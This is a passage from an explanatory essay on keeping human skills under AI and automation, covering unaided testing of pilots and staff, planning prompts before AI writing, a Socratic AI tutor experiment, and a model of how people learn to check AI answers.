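The lawyer who feared losing the ability to read contracts could ask a colleague to plant mistakes in some old ones, then read them without AI. Finding nine of ten missing dates but only four of ten clauses that shift liability would suggest a specific weakness. That weakness might predate the use of AI, so the lawyer would need an earlier result to tell whether AI contributed to it.

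*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes that organisations test their staff before introducing an automated system, record how much they rely on it and how much they practise, and later assess them under controlled conditions without the system's checks. Planted errors help because the assessors know what the staff should have found.

An outage tests how people work without AI, but not under controlled conditions. If a hospital's AI fails on its busiest night and the doctors miss more diagnoses than usual, the crowding could explain both the failure and the missed diagnoses. The paper gives this as the reason real disruptions can't establish the cause by themselves. They can still reveal something nobody had thought to test, as AccComp's missing depreciation entries did.

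Airlines have long tested people without automation. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of US regulators by the DOT Office of Inspector General, describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots who flew with only the basic instruments they would have after a failure. They needed 4 out of 5 to meet the official standard, but their averages ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, in which an aircraft circles while waiting to land. Yet 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and the study concluded that they overestimated their manual skill. This compares U with P, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

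A test measures unaided performance only if people work unaided. One pilot who examines others told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during graded flights, to avoid mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that even hand-flown exercises may not reveal pilots' underlying skill, because pilots know many of the standard ones so well. It recommends adding unexpected exercises.

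### Planning before the AI writes

If people lose knowledge because the AI does their thinking, one remedy is to make them do some of that thinking first. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 American adults write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a client's company.

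For the first brief, about half the participants had an ordinary chatbot next to their document. The others had one that responded to a request with questions before it wrote anything. It asked what message they wanted to convey, who would read the brief and what the reader should do afterwards, then offered choices about how to analyse the problem and structure the text. Everyone used the ordinary chatbot for the second brief.

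The planners wrote better briefs. A language model marked the briefs from 1 to 4 with the formatting removed, and the planners scored 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 points higher on the second. These differences are small (0.29 and 0.21 standard deviations). People marked a fifth of the briefs and scored the planners more than 0.4 points higher each time, but they also saw the headings and layout, which may have helped the planners.

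Three days later, the researchers asked people what their briefs had been about. Among the planners, 65% could name the first topic and 54% the second, compared with 46% and 38% of the others. Surprisingly many people couldn't remember whether they had written about a four-day week, but only about half of the participants came back for this survey, and their chance of a reward didn't depend on remembering. Naming a topic also requires very little engagement with the work.

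The planners set clearer goals in their requests for the second brief and broke the task down more. They noticed only part of this. They reported splitting the first task into smaller steps more than the others did, but did not report setting clearer goals.

Everyone in the experiment had AI for both briefs, so the results show that planning helps people write a brief with AI, but not whether it helps them write a better one without AI. Kewenig and colleagues cite another experiment that did test unaided work. Students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without AI.

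### A tutor that steps in after a mistake

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) measured both what people learned and what they thought they had learned. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a fencing problem. In the problem, a farmer has 200 feet of fence for a rectangular field beside a river and needs none along the bank, so the correct equation is x + 2y = 200.

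Everyone tried three practice problems, such as one about a fence with a gate, and got feedback after each attempt. One group saw only the correct equation. A second group also got a standard explanation, and a third got both, plus an AI's explanation of their mistake. The last group had a Socratic tutor, an AI that asked leading questions until they corrected the mistake themselves or had used up six replies.

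Before a final test, people rated from 1 to 6 how well the instruction had prepared them to answer questions about constraint equations. The test had three harder versions of the practice problems, one question like the farmer's, and one that combined several difficulties.

| | Score on the practised types | Felt prepared (1–6) | Frustration (1–6) | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 3.80 | 3.13 | 6.8 min |
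| Standard explanation | 48% | 3.85 | 3.23 | 6.8 min |
| Explanation of own mistake | 42% | 4.14 | 3.05 | 7.3 min |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 4.67 | 2.53 | 13.3 min |

The Socratic group scored 9 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two groups that only read explanations, a difference that is barely significant at the 5% level. The tutor made no measurable difference on the other two questions.

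How prepared people felt only partly matched how much they had learned. The Socratic group felt better prepared and did score higher on the kinds of problem it had practised. But its lead in feeling prepared was 0.52 standard deviations, about twice its lead on those problems, and the statement people rated was about constraint equations in general, not just the types they had practised. The people who read about their own mistakes felt slightly better prepared than those who read the standard explanation, yet scored slightly lower, though both differences could be chance. Across all 400 people, feeling prepared only weakly predicted scores on the practised types, with a correlation of 0.31.

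People can also underestimate how much they have learned. Kewenig and colleagues cite research by Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) in which students in active classes learned more than others but felt they had learned less. Asher's learners may have enjoyed the effort more because it usually worked. The tutor led them to the right answer after 64% of their mistakes, and those who corrected more mistakes were less frustrated.

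The group that saw only the correct answer had no AI, so its result estimates C, and the Socratic group did better. By contrast, students with Bastani's guided tutor did only as well as those who had books, and people who got feedback from Maier and colleagues on their own AI use ended up close to the group without AI. But the Socratic group practised for nearly twice as long, and Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems.

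### A reason to check the answer

People also do more of the thinking themselves when they have a reason to check what an AI tells them. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) builds this into a mathematical model of how people learn to judge evidence.

Suppose an AI assesses the claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial on trained athletes. The AI correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. A person who copies that answer learns almost nothing they can use on the next claim, whereas asking whether the trial studied the right people lets them practise a rule that works on any subject. Trattner calls asking such a question a check, and it counts even if the person gets the answer wrong, as long as a correct explanation follows.

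A teacher can make people check by asking a question that the AI's verdict doesn't answer, such as which change to the trial would make the claim acceptable. A reason to doubt the AI can also make people check. The theory's boldest assumption is that a check teaches the same amount in either case. If so, people may learn less from an AI that is always right than from one they know to be fallible.

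A warning alone should help, but not for long. If people hear that an AI is right a share r of the time, and give that statement the weight of k answers, then after n answers, m of them right, they judge its reliability to be

(kr + m) / (k + n).

With r = 0.8 and k = 10, their confidence starts at 80%. After 20 right answers it rises to 28/30, or 93%, and they have much less reason to check.

The theory predicts that a warning will improve people's unaided judgement months later if they could have copied the AI's answers, but will make no difference if the task already forced them to check. These predictions have not yet been tested on people. Trattner only simulated learners, and the simulated gains follow from the assumptions. A convincing test would need about 530 people in each group to show that the warning makes a difference of less than 2 percentage points when checking is compulsory.

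Trattner cites research in which people checked an automated aid more after it had failed them than after only a warning, so the benefit the theory predicts from warnings is uncertain. In experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) on the nutrients in meals, people learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they made their own choice and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. Writing down one's own answer first may therefore not be enough if the AI's recommendation arrives before the person has worked out what went wrong.

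The theory is also limited to situations in which a correct explanation follows every answer, and a councillor who reads a briefing rarely gets one. The theory does not address how people keep a skill they already have.

### Flying by hand

Pilots keep their skills partly by switching the automation off. After an analysis found more errors in manual flying, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) urged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2013), made a similar recommendation. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps whole flights.

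This is advice, and the captain decides each time based on weather, traffic and tiredness. The FAA also tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. In training, however, airline pilots must practise certain manoeuvres by hand, including a departure and an arrival on instruments.

A pilot flying by hand may still be following a display called a flight director, which shows her where to steer. This exercises her hands more than her judgement. Casner's pilots, who struggled to track their position without a map, needed practice in judgement. The FAA therefore recommends flying with different combinations of systems turned off, including the flight director.

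It is much less clear how well the advice has worked. Three years after the first alert, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not determined whether airline pilots were flying by hand more often. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of those two allowed it only in "low-threat" surroundings, and its managers said its pilots rarely if ever flew in them. The audit can't show whether practice improved anyone's flying, because nobody had established how much pilots practised. It also predates the 2017 and 2022 guidance.

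### Time, frustration and ways round

All of these remedies use up some of the time that AI saves. Kewenig's planners spent 28 minutes on the first brief, and the others spent 16. On the second brief, without the planning questions, both groups took about 11 minutes and the planners still did slightly better. If that lasted, a few planning sessions would add little time overall. But people wrote both briefs in the same sitting, so nobody knows whether the habit lasts a week.

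The planners also found the work more demanding, felt less in control and rated the AI less helpful, even though they wrote better briefs with it. People who can turn such a feature off probably will, because they notice the extra questions immediately but may never see the brief they would have written without them. The Socratic tutor shows that a slower method doesn't have to be more frustrating, at least for adults who are paid to spend 20 minutes on it.

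Schoolchildren mostly ignored a similar tutor when using it was optional. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial by Oreopoulos and Low of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Khanmigo is meant to guide students without giving answers. The typical student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose slightly, by about as much as with Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Asher's tutor avoided this problem by appearing automatically after every mistake.

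People can still avoid the work when a tool requires effort. On Kewenig's second brief, 40% of participants pasted in much of the task's wording as their request, despite a bonus for the best work. Among those who had just gone through the planning questions, the figure was 37%. A student whose AI tutor doesn't give the answer can open another chatbot. People have less reason to avoid practice they have chosen for themselves.
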